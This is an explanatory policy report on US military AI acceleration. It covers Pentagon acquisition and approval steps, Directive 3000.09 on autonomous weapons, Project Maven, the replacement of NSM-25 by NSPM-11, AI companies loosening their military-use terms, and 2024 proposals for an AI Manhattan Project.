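# Military AI acceleration in US policy: Manhattan Project analogies, Pentagon contracts and the argument for faster development

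## How the US military buys, tests and approves AI

Since about 2017, and much more forcefully since 2024, US officials, advisory commissions and technology companies have argued that the armed forces must develop and field artificial intelligence (AI) faster because national security depends on staying ahead of China and other rivals. Many cite the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, as the model for the government to follow. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, and in June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum directing the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI.

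Whether moving faster makes the country safer depends a good deal on which steps officials shorten or skip, and those steps differ with the kind of AI.

### Three things called military AI

Pentagon components had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Some of these are office software that drafts, searches and summarises. GenAI.mil, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, is one example. The programme is meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial language models.

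Decision-support systems propose or rank options, such as targets, and leave the choice to a person. Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, detects objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. Such weapons don't require recent techniques. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, as an arguable early case.

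People debating military AI in public easily shift between these uses, partly because the same language model can serve as an office tool or as decision support, depending only on the network it runs on and the questions users ask.

### From requirement to use

In an invented example, a headquarters in the Pacific receives several hundred possible targets a day from satellites, drones and intercepted signals, more than its analysts can review. Its staff ask for a language model that reads the reports, ranks the possible targets and gives a reason for each ranking, though an officer will still pick the targets.

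The first step in buying an AI tool is securing the money. A military headquarters can request it in its budget, but only Congress can appropriate funds, and it does so by purpose and by year: research money generally stays available for two years, procurement money for three and operating money for one. An officer cannot simply spend fuel money on a prototype. The Pentagon wants more flexibility. According to Holland & Knight's summary of one of its January 2026 memoranda, each acquisition portfolio must set money aside for inserting new capabilities quickly, starting with the fiscal 2028 budget.

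A contracting official then chooses the legal instrument. An ordinary procurement contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whose long rules cover competition, pricing data, accounting and standard clauses. The accounting rules alone may deter a software company that has never sold to the government. An other transaction agreement avoids most of these rules. Congress lets the Pentagon use such agreements for research and prototypes (sections 4021 and 4022 of title 10 of the US Code). The parties can meet the conditions for a prototype agreement by, for example, giving a significant role to a company that does little traditional defence work. The two sides negotiate nearly everything, including who owns the data and what the customer may do with the product. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, production can follow without a second competition.

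This flexibility leaves the government with weaker standard protections and less pricing information, and terms that regulation would otherwise fix depend on which side has more bargaining power. ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* that a Pentagon instruction has made other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings default ways to buy software since September 2026. In a commercial solutions opening, companies propose their own solutions to a broadly worded problem.

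Announcements of such deals tend to lead with the contract ceiling, the most that the government may pay. Suppose the ranking tool's agreement has a ceiling of $100 million. At signing, the Pentagon might obligate, or legally commit, $3 million and pay it out as the supplier reaches milestones. The agreement allows the Pentagon to spend the other $97 million but does not require it to. Congress may never appropriate that money, or the headquarters may lose interest in the tool. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, however high the ceiling.

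Before the tool can run on a classified system, an official responsible for that system's security must sign an authorization to operate, accepting any remaining risk. The review covers intruders, leaks and tampering, but not the quality of the tool's rankings. In June 2026 another presidential memorandum, NSPM-12, gave the interagency committee that sets security policy for such systems 90 days to review and harmonise its rules, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Although some recent changes loosen control, the September software instruction treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a human to approve AI changes to safety-critical functions, as MeriTalk reported in *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

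In developmental testing, the supplier and the programme office check the tool against its specification. They might replay old cases, plant false reports, and count how often a decoy reaches the top ten. In operational testing, the people who will use the tool try it in realistic conditions, with someone playing the enemy. This can expose failures that no replay will show, such as officers at the end of a night shift accepting the first name on the list without reading the reason. The services' own test organisations run these trials, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, oversees the largest programmes. The ranking tool is probably too small for the Director to oversee.

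Lawyers review new weapons before the Pentagon acquires them to check whether they are indiscriminate by nature, would cause unnecessary suffering, or are banned by a treaty. A program that only sorts a list may not count as a weapon. In that case, the first lawyer to deal with its output could be the one advising the commander on a strike.

The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, makes the final decision. That person must judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and is legally responsible whatever the software recommended. Policy on how much of this a machine may do is changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For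 AI In Setting Military Targets*. The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons must also satisfy the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines them as weapons that, after someone switches them on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can stop them. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may find, track and prioritise targets by themselves but engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

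Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to the first. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and will break off or seek further input if it cannot. Its design and planned use must account for risks to anyone and anything that is not a target. Before fielding, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behavior, and lawyers must have completed their review. A substantial change to the algorithms,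 the targets or the operating environment can restart the approval process. Operational use of a prototype counts as fielding, so it needs approval even if the military acquired the prototype through an other transaction agreement.

Several groups of weapons do not need the senior approvals, including semi-autonomous weapons and some defences under human supervision, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. They must still go through testing and legal review. The invented ranking tool would not need the senior approvals either. On its own, it is arguably not a weapon system, and if engineers connected it to a missile battery while an operator still chose the targets, the battery would be semi-autonomous. The strictest review in US policy on military AI therefore does not cover the use that best suits a general-purpose language model.

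The directive bans no class of autonomous weapons, and a weapon that receives both approvals may go into service. It also applies only to the Pentagon. As the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, it does not cover the CIA, which has operated armed drones.

Its central requirement is that designers build each weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the time available. A person does not have to approve each shot. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they limit what a weapon may attack or decide where to switch it on and for how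 long.

There is a fair case for leaving the phrase undefined, because a ship with seconds to stop a missile and a drone over a city need different arrangements, and a single fixed rule would fit one of them badly. But critics also have good reason to object, since without a definition outsiders have no test that a given weapon could fail. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to add clarity, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the phrase had again gone unexplained. The phrase gets whatever meaning it has from the checks in the approval process, which officials apply out of public view. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the wording had not changed since 2012 and had become central to the US position in international talks, which helps explain why the revision kept it.

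The boundary between the two kinds of weapon is also unclear in some cases. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The glossary excludes a general class of targets, such as every tank of one model, from the meaning of a specific target group, but it does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the scattered tanks one by one.

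The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. No public report of a new text has come to light since, so the 2023 version is the latest available to the public. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that the directive is unchanged, because Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of revisions but not the public, and the Pentagon approved the April targeting doctrine without announcing it.

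### What the Pentagon can waive

Only Congress can change a statute, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, instructions and memoranda, or exempt a programme from them. A large part of what the ranking tool must satisfy before its first use is Pentagon policy of this kind.

| Step | Fixed by statute or other binding law | Set by department policy |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Appropriation by Congress; no commitments beyond it | Which needs enter the budget request |
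| Contract | Competition rules for ordinary contracts; conditions for other transaction agreements | Which instrument officials should prefer |
| Network security | A general duty to protect systems in proportion to risk (Federal Information Security Modernization Act) | The authorisation procedure and the evidence it takes |
| Testing | Operational testing before a major weapons programme enters full production | Most testing of smaller programmes; the tests in Directive 3000.09 |
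| Legal review | The law of war, which binds whether or not a review takes place | The review itself |
| Use | The law of war; military criminal law | Rules of engagement, targeting doctrine, the human-judgment requirement |

Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary waive the two senior approvals and the checks attached to them in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. The January 2026 strategy allows much broader waivers through a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. Holland & Knight lists testing and security authorisation among the "blockers" within the board's remit.

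The Pentagon can also fail to follow its AI policy without formally waiving it. In 2021 it issued six tenets of "Responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and monitoring after deployment. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed ten officials about projects under way. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes these results slightly less concerning. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its implementation plan remained unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight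 office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

### National-security framing and the burden of proof

How readily officials grant waivers depends on how they see the choice. National-security framing presents a choice about AI as a matter of defending the country, which gives speed and secrecy more weight against other aims. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a decisive move toward this framing, from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

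Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon's sponsors must show that it is ready and get approval before it enters service. When the decision is framed as a matter of national security, delay counts as a danger in itself, and the burden of proof shifts towards those who want to wait.

As part of this shift, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days, and systems whose early tests point to low or manageable risk receive interim approval. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*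 that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so details may differ in the final text. The task force's spokesperson told Vincent (2026) that it would not tolerate slow bureaucracy against "a fast-moving threat" (*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

This reasoning is persuasive because officials who count the harm from faulty weapons but not the harm from missing ones will err towards delay, which endangers soldiers under drone attack. Even under the 2023 directive, minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target. Yet the new rule favours approval if officials must sign an explanation for a refusal but not for an approval. The evidence for a refusal also comes largely from testing, which takes time that the official is under pressure to save. Secrecy adds to the problem because outsiders can rarely check how urgent a threat is.

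Counter-drone weapons are close to the best case for reversing the default, because the threat is visible and the target is usually a machine. The argument applies less well to the ranking tool, because the harm from a month's delay in fielding it is hard to measure and its mistakes could hurt people. GAO considers care and speed compatible, saying that responsible development is what allows troops to adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

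## 2012 to 2024: AI comes to be treated as a race, and the first rules are written

Pentagon officials wrote their first rules for weapons that choose their own targets before they began to describe AI as a race. They issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The causes they considered included human error, coding mistakes and enemy hacking. In 2014 the department adopted a strategy in which the main danger was losing its lead.

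### The Third Offset

In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an enemy's larger numbers. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons because it did not want to pay for an army the size of the Soviet one. From the 1970s the Pentagon invested in precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors to find targets for them. By 2014 China and Russia had many guided weapons of their own, and China could bring large numbers of missiles, ships and aircraft to a war near its coast. In November of that year Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a third offset.

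His deputy, Robert Work, concluded that AI and autonomy would supply it. In a speech in December 2015 Work listed what he wanted: machines that learn from data quickly enough to warn of a cyberattack or a missile launch, computers that help commanders decide, electronic aids for individual soldiers, crewed aircraft and ships operating alongside uncrewed ones, and networked weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their communications.

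The idea of an offset fits AI less well than it fitted stealth aircraft. Government programmes produced most of the earlier technology, and rivals took years to copy it. Commercial laboratories, however, were developing modern AI, publishing much of their research and selling the products worldwide. A country can keep a lead in such technology only by putting it to use sooner than others, so a strategy meant to secure superiority easily comes to focus on speed.

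In March 2016 Work said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but that it might face a rival more willing to delegate such decisions and would then have to consider how to compete. Other officials have similarly said that the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

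### Project Maven and the Google protest

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, who stayed on for the first months of the Trump administration, signed the memorandum that created Project Maven on 26 April 2017. He wrote that the department had to do much more with AI and move much faster. He gave Maven's team a narrow first task, which was to build software that would find and label 38 kinds of object in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. The drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the analysts spent their shifts logging vehicles, buildings and people by hand. The software was meant to give them time to interpret what the footage showed.

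The team paid people to label images, had companies train image-recognition models on them, and began using the first version against the Islamic State in December 2017, about eight months after Work's memorandum. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said that software trained on one environment had to be adjusted when it was used in another. Maven was therefore an early example of two things people later argued about, that a small team could field AI in months and that the product then behaved differently in the field.

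Google was one of the companies, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. Most of its employees learned of the work in early 2018, and Gizmodo reported it that March. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

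Google replied that the software was for "non-offensive uses" and flagged images for people to review. This was accurate but incomplete, because an analyst who identifies a vehicle may be supplying the first piece of information for a strike. The employees were right that the company could not guarantee how the military would use the labels. Supporters of the project also had a good point, since tired analysts make mistakes, and better identification can prevent strikes on the wrong car as well as help the military find its target.

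On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

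Work, who had left office by then, was angry. He pointed out that Google had opened an AI centre in Beijing and argued that whatever it developed there would end up with the Chinese military. The protesting employees had asked whether their company should help with targeting, but Work treated the question as a choice between the United States and China, which most of them had not intended.

The project continued with ECS Federal as its main contractor. In December 2019, press reports revealed that Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing intelligence customers, had taken on a central part of the work. The weapons start-up Anduril also joined, and Amazon and Microsoft later held subcontracts. In 2023 most of Maven moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. The employees had changed who built the software and perhaps delayed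 it by a few months, though the Pentagon has published nothing from which to measure the delay. They may also have indirectly influenced the rules.

### Ethical principles as a means to speed

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, spent 15 months consulting experts and the public before it recommended ethical principles for AI in October 2019. It must have begun around July 2018, within weeks of Google's withdrawal. The timing suggests that the Pentagon wanted to answer engineers who distrusted it. The board's own stated reason was that AI would "transform the character of war" and that keeping a competitive advantage in it was essential to national security.

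The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI on 24 February 2020, as it prepared to speed up its use of AI on the battlefield, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). In the Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that the United States "must accelerate the adoption of AI" and that the principles would strengthen its commitment to lawful behaviour as it did so.

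There are five principles, which apply in combat and outside it:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the people involved understand how a system works, and others can audit its methods and data.
- *Reliable*: each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
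- *Governable*: people can disengage or switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The first principle is as vague as the wording of Directive 3000.09, but the fourth is stricter. A Maven model that detects trucks has a defined use, and testers can count the trucks it misses. The principle gives testers little help in deciding what to test in a language model that three million people may ask anything, because such a model has no defined use. Officials wrote the list for the AI of 2019, when this problem rarely arose.

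The Pentagon turned the principles into working policy with the 2021 tenets and an implementation plan that the Department of the Air Force still lists among its AI guidance.

The principles appear to remain in force. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that Directive 3000.09 still required AI in weapons to be consistent with them. The strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January does not name or rescind them, but it requires officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with it. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention ethical use of AI. NSPM-11 requires a revision of Directive 3000.09. If the new text drops the sentence about the principles, weapons programmes will lose the clearest requirement to follow them, even if no one repeals the principles.

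### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise the government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it while chairing the Defense Innovation Board, and Robert Work was his deputy. The other 13 members included the heads of Oracle (Safra Catz) and Amazon's cloud business (Andy Jassy), as well as senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. Several of these companies were competing for Pentagon cloud contracts.

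Commissioners from industry knew the technology far better than most officials did, which was a good reason to appoint them. They also had an interest in recommending more federal spending on AI and computing, since part of the money would go to their employers. The privacy group EPIC had to sue for access to the commission's records and meetings, and a federal judge ruled that open-government laws applied to the commission.

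In their final report of March 2021 the commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips. They asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to raise the Pentagon's spending on AI research to at least $8 billion a year by 2025.

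Actual budgets were far lower. For fiscal 2024 the Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI, although the comparison is rough because officials count AI spending in different ways and much of it is part of larger weapons programmes.

The commissioners' argument began with the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. They reasoned that China had the people, data and money to succeed if current trends continued, and that it required companies to share technology with the armed forces. Chinese officers expected AI to change how wars are fought. The commissioners concluded that an American military without AI might lose to an opponent that could see and decide faster. The argument is coherent, and the 2017 plan is public. The last step is the weakest because it assumes that a lead in AI research becomes an advantage in battle, which depends on training, logistics and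 whether the software works in combat.

Schmidt had been more specific in November 2017, when he predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030. China narrowed the gap, but more slowly than he predicted, and American companies still had the strongest models in 2025.

The same commissioners also asked for caution. They devoted a chapter to testing AI systems and deciding when people are justified in trusting them. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. But they opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, mainly because nobody could verify compliance and they did not expect Russia or China to honour it.

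The commissioners also doubted historical comparisons. They open their report by rejecting several, including the space race, on the ground that AI is not a single breakthrough. Later advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI share much of the commissioners' view of China but not their doubt about such comparisons.

### Was it an arms race?

The language of a race had critics from the beginning. In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and newspapers repeated the remark for years. Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), described three dangers of such talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Race rhetoric alone could discourage careful work and make it harder for countries to talk to each other. It could also start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety.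 If somebody won that race, power would be concentrated in a way that might be bad even for people on the winning side. The paper suggested that governments describe AI as a shared undertaking with benefits for everyone.

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, made a more technical objection in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military AI didn't fit the usual scholarly definition of an arms race, in which rivals build up their forces against each other at an abnormal rate. By one estimate he cited, AI research accounted for less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, closer to the internal combustion engine than to the battleship, and countries adopt such technologies for many reasons besides fear of a rival.

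Scharre still worried that militaries might skip testing because they feared that others would, and that each side's faster systems would push the other to take people out of decisions. Both can happen even when countries spend very little. He objected to the phrase partly because it drew attention to how much AI each side had, when the risk lay in how hastily they fielded it.

Defenders of the race framing answered with Chinese sources. Elsa Kania (2017), then at the think tank CNAS, had shown in *Battlefield Singularity* that Chinese military writers expected "intelligentized" warfare and hoped that AI would let China overtake the United States instead of catching up slowly. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving in that direction. For these defenders, it hardly matters whether the scholarly definition fits, because China has stated its intentions and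 an army that waits for proof of success will be years late.

Kania found that Chinese officers had studied the Third Offset closely and that some of their interest in AI was a reaction to it. American officials then cited Chinese interest as a reason to speed up, much like the process Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had described. Kania did not like the phrase "arms race" either.

Purchasing records give a better idea of scale than doctrine does. *Harnessed Lightning*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy (2021), examined 343 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2020 and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was roughly comparable to what the Pentagon spent, and under 1 percent of China's official defence budget. The contracts covered real military uses, including intelligence analysis and target recognition, so China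 was acting on its plans. But two countries each devoting around 1 percent of a defence budget to a technology were not yet in an arms race in Scharre's sense. The Chinese plans were good evidence for paying attention and for buying AI that worked, but much weaker evidence for accepting less testing, since nothing in them showed that China had gained anything by skipping it.

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War refers to "the AI arms race" as an established fact.

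### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that China's main advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." Under a programme called Replicator, she said, the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks wanted drones in the air and at sea, and also wanted to show that the department could buy something quickly. She said that it would keep to its existing policy on autonomy. The programme received roughly $1 billion over two budget years.

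The programme had delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, according to press reports. The exact number is uncertain because the Pentagon kept many of the figures secret, but no official publicly claimed that the programme had met its goal. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the drones were unreliable, and that others cost too much or took too long to make. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different manufacturers. It moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

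In that account, factories could not produce enough and parts of the technology were not ready. None of the causes was an ethics rule or a long safety review. One programme cannot show that the rules never delay anything, and supporters of Replicator can fairly say that it got hundreds of drones to the forces much sooner than the usual process would have. Still, the Pentagon's most public attempt to move faster before 2025 ran into limits that no waiver would have removed, and testing is meant to find problems such as unreliable drones.

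### The October 2024 memorandum

By 2023 the Biden administration was trying to promote both speed and restraint in the same documents. The Pentagon's AI strategy that year stressed rapid adoption of the best commercial models, and Defense One pointed out that the 2026 strategy did much the same. In November 2023 the State Department issued a legally non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later.

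The fullest attempt was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024. His 2023 executive order on AI had required it. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* noted that it covered a wide range of subjects in nearly 40 pages. GZERO Media (2024) summarized it as telling agencies to "act decisively" in adopting AI while guarding against its risks. In a speech, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan called it the "first-ever strategy for harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" and warned that the country could squander its lead if it did not deploy AI faster than its rivals.

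The limits were in a separate framework issued the same day, which prohibited some uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to target people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data. They could not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

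The framework still allowed a second group of uses, which it called high-impact, under certain conditions. In these uses, AI output was a principal basis for decisions that could seriously endanger safety, rights or national security. The target-ranking tool described earlier would very probably have qualified. Its owners would have had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, test the tool in realistic conditions, have people outside the development team review it, train its users and monitor it afterwards. These checks would have been mandatory even though the tool did not need the senior approvals of Directive 3000.09. An agency's chief AI officer could waive them if they seriously obstructed critical operations.

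These rules were vulnerable to a change of president. Biden signed them 12 days before an election that his party lost, and the framework gave agencies months to put the required practices in place. In January 2025, *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) noted that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day in office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order that day but left the memorandum in place for another 16 months.

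On 5 June 2026 he replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, which rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". The text does not name the framework, but that was the main guidance associated with NSM-25, so it has almost certainly lapsed too. In its place, NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex. The policy is supposed to stay close, where appropriate, to the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules have their own category of high-impact AI and minimum safeguards, so some of the lost requirements could return.

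The bar on taking humans out of nuclear decisions has more support in law, because Congress wrote a similar policy into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No comparable statute supports the condition on casualty estimates, although the law of war still obliges commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. For autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. It requires an annual report on their approval and deployment until the end of 2029 and, since the act for fiscal 2026, notice of any waiver under Directive 3000.09.

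The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the repeal by describing NSM-25 as outdated and saying that it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single suppliers. It gives no example of a system that the old rules delayed. There may be some in classified programmes, and written assessments and independent reviews do take time. But the rules were in effect so briefly, and mostly under an administration that disliked them, that nobody outside government can say how much they slowed adoption.

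EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, expressed less alarm about the text. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, saw "more continuity than change" in it, since Biden and Trump both wanted faster adoption and commanders who answer for the results. He doubted that the Trump White House would carry out the accountability it promised. He is right about the shared aims, but Biden's NSM-25 came with a published list of things agencies could not do with AI, while Trump's NSPM-11 prohibits fewer uses and describes them in more general terms, such as censorship and unlawful surveillance.

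### The laboratories change their terms

Until 2024, some limits on military AI came from the private companies that owned the best models, because their terms of use applied to soldiers too. Within 13 months, four of the largest developers loosened those terms.

| Company | Date | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" use | Dropped "military and warfare"; kept a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons" |
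| Anthropic | June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Exceptions for selected government agencies, such as "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis"; kept limits on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations |
| Meta | 4 November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
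| Google | 4 February 2025 | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed both pledges; promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights |

OpenAI made its change without announcing it, and The Intercept reported it two days later. The company said it wanted to permit national security work such as its cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril defend against drones, and described the work as protecting American personnel. Its policy still included the ban on weapons, which left open whether software that helps shoot down a drone counts as part of a weapon. Google's employees had raised the same kind of question about labelling video.

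Meta lifted its ban on American military use of Llama days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of the model. The ban had restrained American forces, which respect licence terms, but had not stopped the Chinese researchers, because anyone can download Llama. This was a strong practical argument against banning military use of a downloadable model. It applies much less to a company that runs its models on its own servers and can refuse a customer.

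Google's reasons were closer to those of the commission that its former chief executive had led. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it. Competition with China was as common a theme in 2018, when Google made the pledges, so it cannot be the whole explanation. By 2025 the models were useful for many more military tasks and cost far more to build, and Google's rivals were seeking the Pentagon's business. The companies' public statements do not show how far they acted from conviction rather than commercial interest.

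Employees had also lost influence. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and around 200 at its AI laboratory signed a letter asking the company to end its military work. Google kept its contracts. Anthropic's terms still restricted use for weapons and domestic surveillance, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk for refusing to drop those limits.

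## 2024: the proposals for an AI Manhattan Project, compared with the original

The National Security Commission on AI had declined in 2021 to compare AI with the space race, but two proposals in 2024 centred on a similar comparison, with the Manhattan Project. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, much as it had with the atomic bomb. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Aschenbrenner thought private companies' security was too weak for the job, while the commissioners mainly wanted the companies to go faster.

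### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner made his case in a series of essays, Situational Awareness. He expected AI that could do a remote employee's work by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence, meaning systems "much smarter than humans", by 2030. He thought Washington would be slow to notice and then react suddenly, as Congress had when it went from near-indifference about Covid to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. He expected officials to ask around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in a laboratory. By 2028, he predicted, a few hundred researchers would be working in a secure location with a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

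Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *The Project* argued that a government AI project need not mean nationalising the laboratories. He imagined a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He admitted that this would give private firms unusual control over such a powerful weapon, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one. Congress had known almost nothing about the original Manhattan Project, so he suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders.

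His strongest reason is the risk of theft. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file, and a spy who copies the file has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to protect their weights from a determined state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The public record supports a weaker claim. In March 2024, for example, federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies.

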